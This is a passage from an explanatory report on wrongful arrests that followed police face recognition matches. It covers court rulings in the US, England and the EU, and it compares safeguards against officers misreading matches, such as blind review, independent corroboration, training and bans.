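But Levy found no deliberate or reckless deception in the warrant request. Woodruff has a large rose tattoo on her right arm. Oliver had seen a criminal record that mentioned a tattoo there, although he could see none on the woman in the footage. Levy accepted that leaving this out may have been negligent, but the record didn't give the tattoo's size, so as far as Oliver knew, it might have been too small to show up on video. Nothing suggested that Oliver had known about the pregnancy. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a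 fifteen-minute drive to her house would have revealed it, but Levy found that an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence has no legal duty to investigate further.

The ACLU had also argued to the court that a line-up after a face search can't supply probable cause, because the search picks people who look like the culprit. Levy called the ACLU's points about the technology compelling but did not rule on them, because Woodruff's side had said on the record that it was not making that argument. She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since nobody had found an earlier case that would have warned her. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal, according to White in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

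A judge in Kentucky refused to give a detective immunity over a face match. The fullest account is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the cameras got a clear view of his face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in a different name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but the case record doesn't give his reasons.

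According to the lawsuit, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features and complexions differed. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer said only that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

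Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had relied on an earlier case in which an officer was not liable for failing to check information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to check an AI system's. The officer in the earlier case had also not been accused of misleading a judge.

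Kilmer also argued that no court had ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith pointed to general rulings against using unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements. In any case, he said, some conduct is so obviously unlawful that no precedent is needed. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by is a bank robber, and then tells a judge that "investigative tools" identified one of them. Meredith wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it without question is much the same mistake.

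| | Woodruff | Osorio |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of identity besides the search | The victim picked her from a line-up | The detective compared two pictures |
| Alleged deception | The judge found nothing deliberate or reckless | The detective allegedly hid the face search from the court |
| Argument that a match can't justify an arrest | Her side declined to make it | Central to the ruling |
| Stage of the case | Both sides had gathered evidence | The judge had to assume that the allegations were true |
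| Result | Judgment for the officer | The lawsuit continues |

The line-up and the alleged concealment explain most of the difference. If Kilmer had told the court about the search and the bank teller had picked Osorio's photograph, his position would have looked much more like Oliver's. A witness's pick can add very little evidence after a face search, as the earlier worked example showed, yet it could decide whether an officer has to pay damages.

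The two judges may also disagree about the law. Levy would have looked for a similar earlier case, while Meredith thought the conduct so obviously wrong that he didn't need one. Both courts are in the same federal circuit, but neither has to follow the other, and Levy's comment on immunity was not part of her decision. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still get immunity if the evidence favours him more than the complaint does.

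### Can the city be responsible?

Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), an arrested person who sues an American city must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not just that the city employed the officer. Poor training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which usually means it knew about a pattern of similar violations and did nothing. Cities do not have qualified immunity, so a claim against the city can succeed where one against the officer fails.

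Jason Killinger's lawsuit against Reno, Nevada, tests this route. In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. A new officer, Richard Jager, arrested him for trespassing, although Killinger had several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager rang his sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest so that police could check the man's fingerprints. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's vehicle licensing department.

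According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, and took full responsibility for it. The case only partly fits Elish's crumple zone. A junior officer took the blame for a system that other people had set up, but he was holding the evidence that should have stopped him. The sergeant had the same information, and the department had no policy on casino alerts, so blaming Jager alone would leave the next officer just as likely to make a similar arrest.

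Killinger's lawyers are therefore trying to prove that the city was at fault. They allege that a lack of training led officers to make thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, and they have asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that, according to court records, a superior ordered a detective not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. It also reports conflicting estimates of how often the casino's alerts were wrong. The casino's security director put the figure at about 10%, while a former guard put it at about 50% and described false matches with scores of 100%.

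Even the lower figure is bad for the city. If one alert in ten is wrong and officers make 200 arrests on alerts alone, they will arrest the wrong person about 20 times. A department that tracked the outcomes of its casino arrests would have noticed the errors. Deliberate indifference concerns this kind of failure, although a court would still have to decide whether Reno's managers knew enough.

The casino settled with Killinger, and Detroit settled with Michael Oliver, another man its police wrongly arrested after a face match. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the defendants raised every defence described above, then withdrew their motion and settled in 2024. Settlements get money to the victim sooner, but they don't produce rulings. Immunity depends on earlier rulings, so each settlement leaves the next officer free to argue that the law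 was unclear.

A settlement can, however, require things that a court would rarely order. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whose arrest for shoplifting began with the Michigan lead report described earlier. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) in his case also required the police department to audit the arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. The audit could reveal mistakes that nobody had sued over, because the auditors had to establish whether police had used a line-up and whether they had an independent reason for the arrest.

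### An arrest across state lines

Angela Lipps's case involved more agencies than Woodruff's, and she spent much longer in jail. Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* summarises her allegations. A woman had used false identification to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search that returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. The image used in the search was apparently connected with a fake identity document, so it may not have shown the thief. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, received the lead and requested a warrant.

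Federal marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting extradition and about two more in North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

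Extradition did little to test the identification. Under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), once a governor has approved an extradition, a court in the state holding the prisoner can't reconsider probable cause. It can only consider whether the papers are in order, whether the prisoner has been charged with a crime, whether she is the person named in the papers, and whether she is a fugitive. The papers did name Lipps, and the court that could review whether they should have was in North Dakota. She could have argued that she was not a fugitive because she had never been to North Dakota, but she would have had to prove it from jail.

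Lipps is suing Fargo and Heck for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes their answer to the suit. They say that other agencies ran the searches and that investigators also used other methods. They deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified, and say that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties the city doesn't control. They acknowledge that Fargo's police had no written policy on face recognition and no training of their own in how to use it.

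An officer who only receives search results needs at least as much guidance as one who runs searches, as Dillon's case also suggests, because the recipient sees less of how the results were produced. The city may think it needed no policy because it had no software. If the court accepts Fargo's argument, a department could reduce its liability by letting neighbouring departments run the searches.

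### Searches that nobody mentions

All these claims depend on the arrested person finding out that police used a machine. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a report can hide this. An officer writes that a review of the footage and "subsequent investigation" identified a vehicle. Police then add the ordinary evidence they found later to the file, and the defence has no reason to ask how they got from the footage to the owner.

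In *Ohio v. Tolbert*, police investigating a February 2024 killing in Cleveland sent shop footage to a state intelligence group, which searched for a man's face with Clearview AI and got Qeyeon Tolbert's name. The footage did not show the crime, but a detective testified that the man in it had the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk as the shooter, according to an account quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The detective then obtained a search warrant without telling the judge about the face search.

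Tolbert's lawyers compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own for a warrant. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* reports that the trial judge agreed and barred prosecutors from using what police had found. Prosecutors appealed, and no decision appears to be public.

Barring evidence gives police a strong reason to be open, because they could lose a murder case. But unlike damages, it helps only people against whom police found something, including guilty people, and does nothing for an innocent person whose home police searched without finding anything. In Tolbert's case, the software may have picked the right man. The judge objected that police had too little evidence to justify a search, which doesn't depend on who committed the murder.

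Defendants who do learn about a search may still not get the details. Willie Allen Lynch, the defendant in the Florida crack cocaine case, asked for the photographs of the other candidates. He had never seen them, so he couldn't show that any of them looked like the dealer, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld his conviction partly for that reason. A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) and ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the software, its error rates and the analyst.

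A defendant who knows what to ask for may still be refused it because it is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing even though the company would not reveal how it weighed the factors. The court required a written warning about the tool's limits, but without the weights nobody can check whether a particular score is wrong.

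Vendors also use warnings to protect themselves. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reports that the contract for Cleveland's software says the product cannot be guaranteed. The ACLU of Maryland told the state police that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had gone ahead despite receiving a warning that a match was not enough.

Police policies can also contain disclaimers. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that violations can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges, apparently to keep the policy from being used in lawsuits. It is unclear whether Florence's police use this wording. In Osorio's case the judge used the department's policy anyway, because it showed Kilmer had notice that a match was not enough. Internal discipline can be a weak substitute for a lawsuit. Jacksonville Beach later promoted the detective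 in Dillon's case to corporal, according to the *First Amended Complaint*.

Perritt, a law professor, thinks existing remedies are enough if defendants get better information. Lawyers already know how to challenge an eyewitness, and they could challenge a face match the same way. Perritt accepts that a wrongful arrest does great harm even if the case later fails, but points out that this is true of any wrongful arrest. That is a fair objection to treating face recognition as unique. Perritt's argument depends on disclosure, though, and police have some reason to avoid it.

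In late 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drink-driving and filed a report that disclosed help from an AI writing tool. The Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI* reports that a court commissioner released the driver because he couldn't tell which statements came from the trooper. The prosecution could continue, and the department said officers must check drafts against the recordings. But a trooper who hadn't disclosed the software would probably have had no trouble, so disclosure rules with no penalty for silence can end up punishing only the officers who follow them.

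### England and Wales

English police can usually arrest somebody without a warrant if they reasonably suspect an offence and reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary. If the person sues for false imprisonment, the police have to justify the arrest, and the claimant doesn't have to overcome anything like qualified immunity. The chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful acts, which largely solves the problem of many hands for compensation, because the claimant doesn't have to work out which officer to blame.

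Reasonable suspicion is a low standard for arrest. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion but can base it on what a colleague said, even if the colleague was wrong. An order to arrest somebody is not enough on its own. An officer who believes a briefing that a man "matches" a burglar may therefore act lawfully on someone else's misreading.

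Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, has challenged an arrest of this kind. According to The Guardian, police arrested him at home in Southampton in January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited, and held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police had matched his photograph to footage of the suspect. The force said the arrest was based on officers' own visual assessment after the match.

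If that is right, a person made the decision, and a court would ask whether the assessment was reasonable. But the experiments with labelled faces suggest that an assessment made after a match is not the independent check the force's answer implies. Choudhury's claim is harder to make if the court treats the assessment as independent.

If a case reaches trial, English courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. The Post Office scandal showed the dangers of the presumption. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015, in many cases because faulty accounting software, Horizon, showed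 money missing from their branches. Defendants had to challenge the software without access to the records that would have revealed its faults.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Reform would help most in cases like Denmark's faulty phone maps, where the software itself went wrong. It would help less with misreading, because a prosecutor could prove that face search software was reliable without proving anything about who committed the burglary.

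### Rights against automated decisions in the EU

The European Union's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive prohibits police from making decisions that seriously affect someone based solely on automated processing, unless EU or national law permits it with safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene. People can also complain to a regulator, go to court, and claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful processing of their data.

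The word "solely" excludes most of the cases above, because an officer always looked at something before the arrest. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may narrow that exclusion. The court held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, which doesn't govern police investigations, but the rule for police has similar wording. If courts apply the same reasoning to police, an officer's mere approval of a face match would not exempt the decision from the rule.

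Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in decisions that rest on its output and seriously affect them. The right applies even if a human took part in the decision, so it is broader than the ban on solely automated decisions. There are exceptions, and people can ask for an explanation only if they know the system was used. The 2016 directive lets governments delay or withhold that information when disclosing it would obstruct an investigation.

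## Which safeguards reduce misreading?

Damages come after a wrongful arrest, and many people never get them. Police forces and lawmakers have also tried safeguards at every stage of the decision chain to keep misread outputs from leading to an arrest. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on working police officers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related tasks or from asking whether a rule would have prevented a known wrongful arrest.

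Detroit has some of the most detailed rules because its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams required them. The terms are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028.

### Before the search

A minimum standard for probe images is meant to stop police from searching with pictures too poor for the software. In Detroit, the examiner who runs the search must first describe the image's quality on a form and must refuse the request if the image is "unsuitable".

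The tests described earlier show that poor images make scores less reliable, so a standard for image quality makes sense. But Detroit's policy doesn't define "unsuitable". A numerical minimum, such as the 64 pixels between the eyes in the guidance cited by Dillon's lawyers, would leave less room for argument. It would also be easier to cheat, because an examiner can enlarge a blurred face until it has enough pixels. Detroit's paperwork must therefore show the original picture and any edited version, and list whatever makes the result less reliable, such as low light or a turned head.

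Detroit also limits face searches to robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious home invasions. This rule would have barred the search that led police to Williams, because they were looking for a shoplifter, but not the one that led them to Porcha Woodruff, because carjacking is a form of robbery. The rule reduces the number of searches, but it doesn't make the results easier to read. The remaining errors also fall on people suspected of the most serious crimes, who are likely to spend longest in jail.

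Montana police need a warrant before requesting a facial recognition search in a serious case, unless somebody is in imminent danger, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*. The warrant requirement lets a judge block a frivolous search, but it doesn't stop a detective from misreading the result, because the judge rules before the search is run.

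Some laws set a standard for facial recognition software. Since 2022, Virginia has required a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test. Like the accuracy figures discussed earlier, this rate doesn't cover searches in which the culprit is not in the database. A limit on false matches would be more useful.

### At the output

Police forces can hide similarity scores from the reviewers who compare faces. Random scores changed how similar faces looked to Stewart and Kukucka's participants, and hiding the scores should prevent that. But accurate scores helped Mueller's participants tell close calls from clear ones, so a reasonable compromise is to show the score only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The report that Detroit's examiners send to detectives has a box for the number of faces the search returned, but none for a similarity score.

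Detroit has also reworded its report to warn that any result "will always be false" when the suspect's photograph isn't in the database, which few people would guess from a percentage. This is better than a bare statement that a match is not an identification, but there is little reason to expect a warning to work alone, since the Michigan report that named Williams had one in bold capitals.

Descriptions of uncertainty in words can be misread. Martire and colleagues (2013) found that people who heard that forensic evidence gave weak support for guilt sometimes treated it as evidence of innocence. Numbers are easier to interpret as counts than as probabilities. In a 2017 meta-analysis of problems like the live alert example, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4% of people got the right answer when the problem gave probabilities, and about 24% when it gave counts of people. A handset could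 display, "Of the last 26 alerts here, 9 were correct." Most people got the problems wrong even with counts, but this message gives the officer the answer without any calculation. To produce it, a force would have to record how each alert turned out. Adding an explanation of the match is less promising, since explanations did not raise Dutch officers' trust in the advice they received.

Reporting the whole candidate list would show a detective how many other people the software found similar. But people make more mistakes with longer lists, and any innocent person the detective sees on the list could become a suspect. It may be safer to tell the detective how many candidates there were and give the full list only to the prosecutor and the defence.

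Defence lawyers can't count on receiving full information about a face search. The Jersey Vindicator reports that New Jersey's Supreme Court has rejected a "mechanical application" of the *Arteaga* ruling, which had required prosecutors to disclose 13 categories of material about a face search. Judges must now decide case by case, although defendants should generally get basic information about the system. In Detroit, police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when face recognition was part of the evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

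### A second examiner

Many forces require a second person to check a match. The check can catch a careless mistake, but it becomes a formality if the second person already knows what the first one decided.

Forensic scientists have developed a method called linear sequential unmasking, which controls when an examiner learns each piece of information. Dror and colleagues described it in 2015. The examiner first studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's sample. In a face search, it could work like this:

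1. The examiner sees only the probe image, and records its visible features and whether it is good enough to compare.
2. The examiner compares it with the candidates, in random order and without names, scores or criminal records, and records a conclusion.
3. The examiner then sees the score and the facts of the case. The examiner may change the conclusion, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change.
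4. A second examiner repeats these steps without knowing the first one's answer.

The best evidence for having other examiners check a match independently comes from fingerprints. Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners declared a false match, and in every case other examiners' independent judgments of the same pair would have exposed the error.

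Independent judgements also help when comparing faces. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, 57 forensic face examiners rated 20 difficult pairs without seeing a computer's answer. Averaging a typical examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs perfectly, which was better than combining two examiners' ratings. Carragher and Hancock's participants, who saw the machine's answer first, did worse than the machine alone. The two studies used different people and photographs, but a likely reason for the gap in results is that independent errors partly cancel out, while people who see an answer first tend to copy some of its errors.

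Suppose an examiner wrongly accepts 10% of innocent lookalikes. If a second examiner's errors were independent of the first's, only 1% would get past both. In practice their errors will overlap, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. If the second examiner accepts half of the lookalikes that the first accepted, 5% get through. If seeing the first examiner's answer raises that share to 80%, 8% get through, and the second check catches only a fifth of the first examiner's errors.

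Woodruff's case suggests how a non-blind check can fail. After Williams's arrest, Detroit adopted a policy with "three independent sign offs", according to the police statement in Fox 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. An investigator, an analyst and a manager approved the match with Woodruff in 2023. The new policy requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign, but it doesn't require them to hide the first examiner's choice from the second. Detroit is stricter about photo line-ups, where the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.

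Blind review also can't help when two people look alike. The London system that flagged Shaun Thompson had matched him to his brother, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Two careful examiners might both have accepted that match.

### Before an arrest

Independent corroboration means finding evidence that doesn't depend on the face. In the known wrongful arrests, police skipped this step more often than any other. Jones (2026) notes in *The Face of Criminality* that Detroit police did little to corroborate the match before they obtained a warrant for Williams.

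The common American rule that a match is only a lead failed to prevent this because it didn't specify what further investigation had to follow. A detective could compare the two pictures, or show the suspect's photograph to a witness, and believe that this met the requirement. Detroit's policy after Williams's arrest also treated a match as only a tip, and police still arrested Woodruff after a match and a line-up. The ACLU of Michigan says that line-ups based only on a face match led to each of Detroit's wrongful arrests involving the technology.

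Detroit tightened its rules in August 2023, after Woodruff came forward. The police chief, James White, said officers would need other evidence that the suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Under the settlement, police may not hold a photo line-up unless a supervisor has confirmed independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and they may not make an arrest based only on a face match and a line-up. Two commanding officers must approve an arrest that follows a face match, and the face search report must accompany any warrant request.

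Indiana has a narrower rule, in force since July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who used face recognition to identify a suspect from holding a line-up unless they have other evidence to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. But the section doesn't restrict arrests. A detective could skip the line-up and request a warrant, as an Indiana detective did in the Clearview case described earlier. It also doesn't require the other evidence to be independent, so a detective might argue that comparing the pictures by eye is enough.

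New Jersey lawmakers were considering legislation on facial recognition and arrest warrants in October 2026, according to *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026). A rule about warrants could close the gap that Indiana left if it specified what other evidence police must have. Two related but more cautious bills would have the attorney general study police use of AI and recommend statewide policies, one for facial recognition and the other for AI-written reports (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

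| | Detroit | Indiana | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up after a match alone | Banned | Banned | No rule in the two study bills |
| Arrest after a match and a line-up | Banned | Not covered by the face recognition section | Legislation on warrants under consideration |
| Other evidence required | Independent and reliable | Must support a belief that the suspect did it | To be decided |
| Status | In force, with court enforcement until 2028 | In force | Pending |

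Virginia's law keeps face-search matches out of warrant applications. Senator Scott Surovell told Public News Service (2022) that police could use a match only to clear somebody, not to establish probable cause. This stops a judge from being impressed by a match percentage, but the judge may then hear about a confident witness without learning that a face search put the suspect in the line-up. Detroit gives the judge the search report and requires other evidence, which seems better.

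If police had followed Detroit's rule, they would not have arrested Woodruff or Dillon, because neither case had independent evidence of identity. They also would not have arrested Osorio, since by Osorio's account the detective had only compared two pictures. These cases are good evidence that the rule addresses the right mistake, but they don't show how often officers will comply.

Police could technically satisfy a requirement for independent evidence by citing something that also fits many innocent people. Suppose a suspect found through a face search has a 10% chance of being guilty, and police discover that he lives in the city where the crime took place. If every culprit lives there but so do 60% of innocent candidates, his chance of guilt rises only to about 16%. Suppose they instead find that his phone was at the scene. If that is true of 80% of culprits but only one in 1,000 innocent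 candidates, his chance of guilt rises to about 99%. Both facts are independent of his face, but only the phone evidence is strong enough to justify an arrest.

Detroit's form has boxes for DNA and fingerprint matches, phone records and "witness statements". A detective could tick the last box based only on a line-up pick, which is not enough under the policy. The commanding officers should therefore ask what the witness said, and whether police had already shown the witness the suspect's face.

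### After the event

Police can use logs and audits to check whether the other safeguards work. There is some evidence that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

Detroit's police must report every week how many face recognition searches they ran, for which crimes, and how many produced leads. An annual report must cover lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped. Neither report has to include how many leads pointed to the wrong person, so the public may not learn how often the technology failed. To publish an error count, police would have to track each lead to its outcome and distinguish the leads they disproved from those they dropped.

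The city must also keep a record of its searches for at least a year. Christopher Gatlin's wrongful arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, so a log kept for only one year would have been gone by then.

British records are also incomplete. The government has acknowledged that it doesn't keep a central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. Only two police forces had published entries in the national register of algorithmic tools by 2025, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. The UK's data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations in August 2026. It found the forces complied better when using live face recognition than when running retrospective searches, which attract less public attention.

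### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that police use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

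Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a search for an unknown person's face, before anyone acts on it. But this requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country can therefore exempt its police from the check, even though a mistaken identification could put someone in jail. Even then, the Act forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a retrospective face search.

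These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police and biometric systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The most important part of the two-person rule is that the two people check the output separately. In another flight simulation in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs working together followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Two officers who look at the same alert together may therefore be as likely to misread it as one officer alone.

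*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether making officers aware of automation bias is the right goal. The Act requires the developer to enable this awareness, but the bias also depends on conditions that only the police force controls, such as workload and incentives. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a court would have to establish that an officer relied on the machine too much, and often nobody knows what the officer would have decided without it. The Act names no other psychological bias, so it doesn't explicitly address officers who follow a machine only when it agrees with them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI.

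In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies also do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve the algorithm's use.

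People sometimes catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who received some wrong risk scores because of a software fault. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But they also had other information about each family, while an officer comparing two faces usually has no other information about the person.

Laux (2023) accepts that individual overseers are unreliable, but thinks institutions can be designed to account for this, for example by making several people decide together and checking their work. Despite their apparent differences, Laux and Green both want proof of effective oversight instead of a signature.

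Green's argument is strong against a rule that an officer must look at a match before acting on it, because the experiments show that a wrong label affects what the officer accepts. It is much weaker against a rule that requires corroboration, because an officer who finds that a suspect was at work 400 miles away doesn't need to be good at comparing faces or resisting a machine's advice.

### The UK's planned framework

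British police use live face recognition without a law written specifically for it. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge by Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo, finding that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy placed sufficient legal limits on its use.

The UK government intends to include a framework for police facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the plan was announced in November 2026 after a consultation that drew 13,845 responses. It includes an independent regulator that could pause deployments and would consult on a new code of practice. Forces would need evidence from independent testing that their software isn't biased by age, sex or race.

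Twelve rights groups have proposed that a judge or independent authority should approve every live deployment of face recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. They would also ban searches that use composite images such as police sketches, one of the worst kinds of probe image. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner wants legislation before police there start using live face recognition.

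The announced measures mostly concern when police may use the technology and how well it performs. They would help with biased software and excessive deployments, but even if the software passed every bias test, officers could still arrest someone after a match and a brief visual check. Alvi Choudhury was arrested after such a check, although Thames Valley Police also told him in writing that his arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. The code of practice could address this by stating what further evidence officers need after a match before they arrest someone.

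### Training

Detroit's detectives must take a course on how a face search works, how image quality affects it, and why a lead is not a positive identification. The course also covers the city's rules, how to read the search report, and evidence that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin. Detectives must confirm that they have taken the course before they request a search. A department without such a course may face the failure-to-train claims described earlier, so it has a legal reason to offer one whether or not the training works.

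Training people to compare faces has had disappointing results. Towler and colleagues (2019) tested professional courses and found that those lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, while a three-day course brought modest gains on some tests. Nearly all the trainees thought they had improved, which is worrying because examiners who become more confident but no more accurate may be harder to correct.

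Training about automation is more promising. In the flight simulation with pairs and individuals, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed problems the machine had not flagged. In a process control experiment with only 24 participants, Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some participants experience rare failures of an automated aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

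Detroit's training topics don't include practice with false matches. Adding some would be inexpensive, and the department could use the same exercise to test the course by giving detectives a mixture of right and wrong matches before and after training and counting how many they would pursue to an arrest. No police force appears to have published such a test, so it is unclear whether current training changes officers' decisions.

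### Bans

A ban on a technology prevents police from misreading its output if they obey the ban, but officers sometimes ask someone else to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department after the city's 2020 ban. Such a search may be more dangerous than an authorised one, because the officers have a reason to leave it out of the file.

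Exceptions can also greatly weaken a ban. The Hawaii State Legislature's bill *Relating to Law Enforcement* (2026) prohibits police from using biometric surveillance on a person but makes an exception when an officer reasonably suspects the person of a crime. Police could probably use that exception for most searches in criminal investigations.

The main argument against a ban is that police would fail to identify some guilty people. The Metropolitan Police says its live cameras have led to more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Police might have made some of those arrests without the cameras, and an arrest doesn't show that somebody was guilty. The cameras also may not have led to every arrest credited to them. Police in Suffolk reported four arrests from three live deployments in August 2026, but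 two of them came from a deployment that produced no alerts.

Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities and found that police adoption of face recognition was associated with lower rates of violent crime. But cities that adopt the technology may differ from others in ways the comparison can't fully account for.

Suppose, hypothetically, that searches produce 1,000 leads, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. A ban on the searches would prevent all 300 possible wrongful arrests but give up all 700 correct leads. If a rule instead requires police to corroborate each lead before acting on it, and they find strong independent evidence for 80% of the correct leads and 2% of the wrong ones, they can act on 560 correct leads and 6 wrong ones. On these figures, the rule looks much better than a ban. But if officers accept weak evidence and "corroborate" half of the wrong leads,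 150 innocent people face arrest, and the case for a ban becomes much stronger.

These numbers apply to searches for a suspect in a particular crime. Many people oppose live face recognition because it scans everybody who walks past, and no corroboration rule would change that.

### The safeguards ranked by evidence

The ranking below reflects how well each safeguard's effect has been shown, not how much good it might do.

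| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stricter thresholds and better probe images | Direct tests of police software | Reduces wrong names, but not overconfidence in those that remain |
| 2 | Blind, independent review | Experiments with fingerprint and face examiners | Fails when the faces really are alike |
| 3 | Independent corroboration | Arithmetic, and known arrests it would have prevented | Nobody has measured compliance or lost arrests |
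| 4 | Showing past results as counts | Many experiments on similar problems, few with police | Needs reliable records of outcomes |
| 5 | Training about automation bias | A few laboratory studies | Effects are partial and may fade |
| 6 | Logs, audits and published errors | One experiment on accountability | Works only if someone acts on the findings |
| 7 | Warnings and non-blind sign-offs | Little, and several known failures | Easily become a formality |

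Bans don't fit on this scale. They would prevent misreading if police obeyed them, but nobody has reliably measured how many crimes go unsolved because of them.

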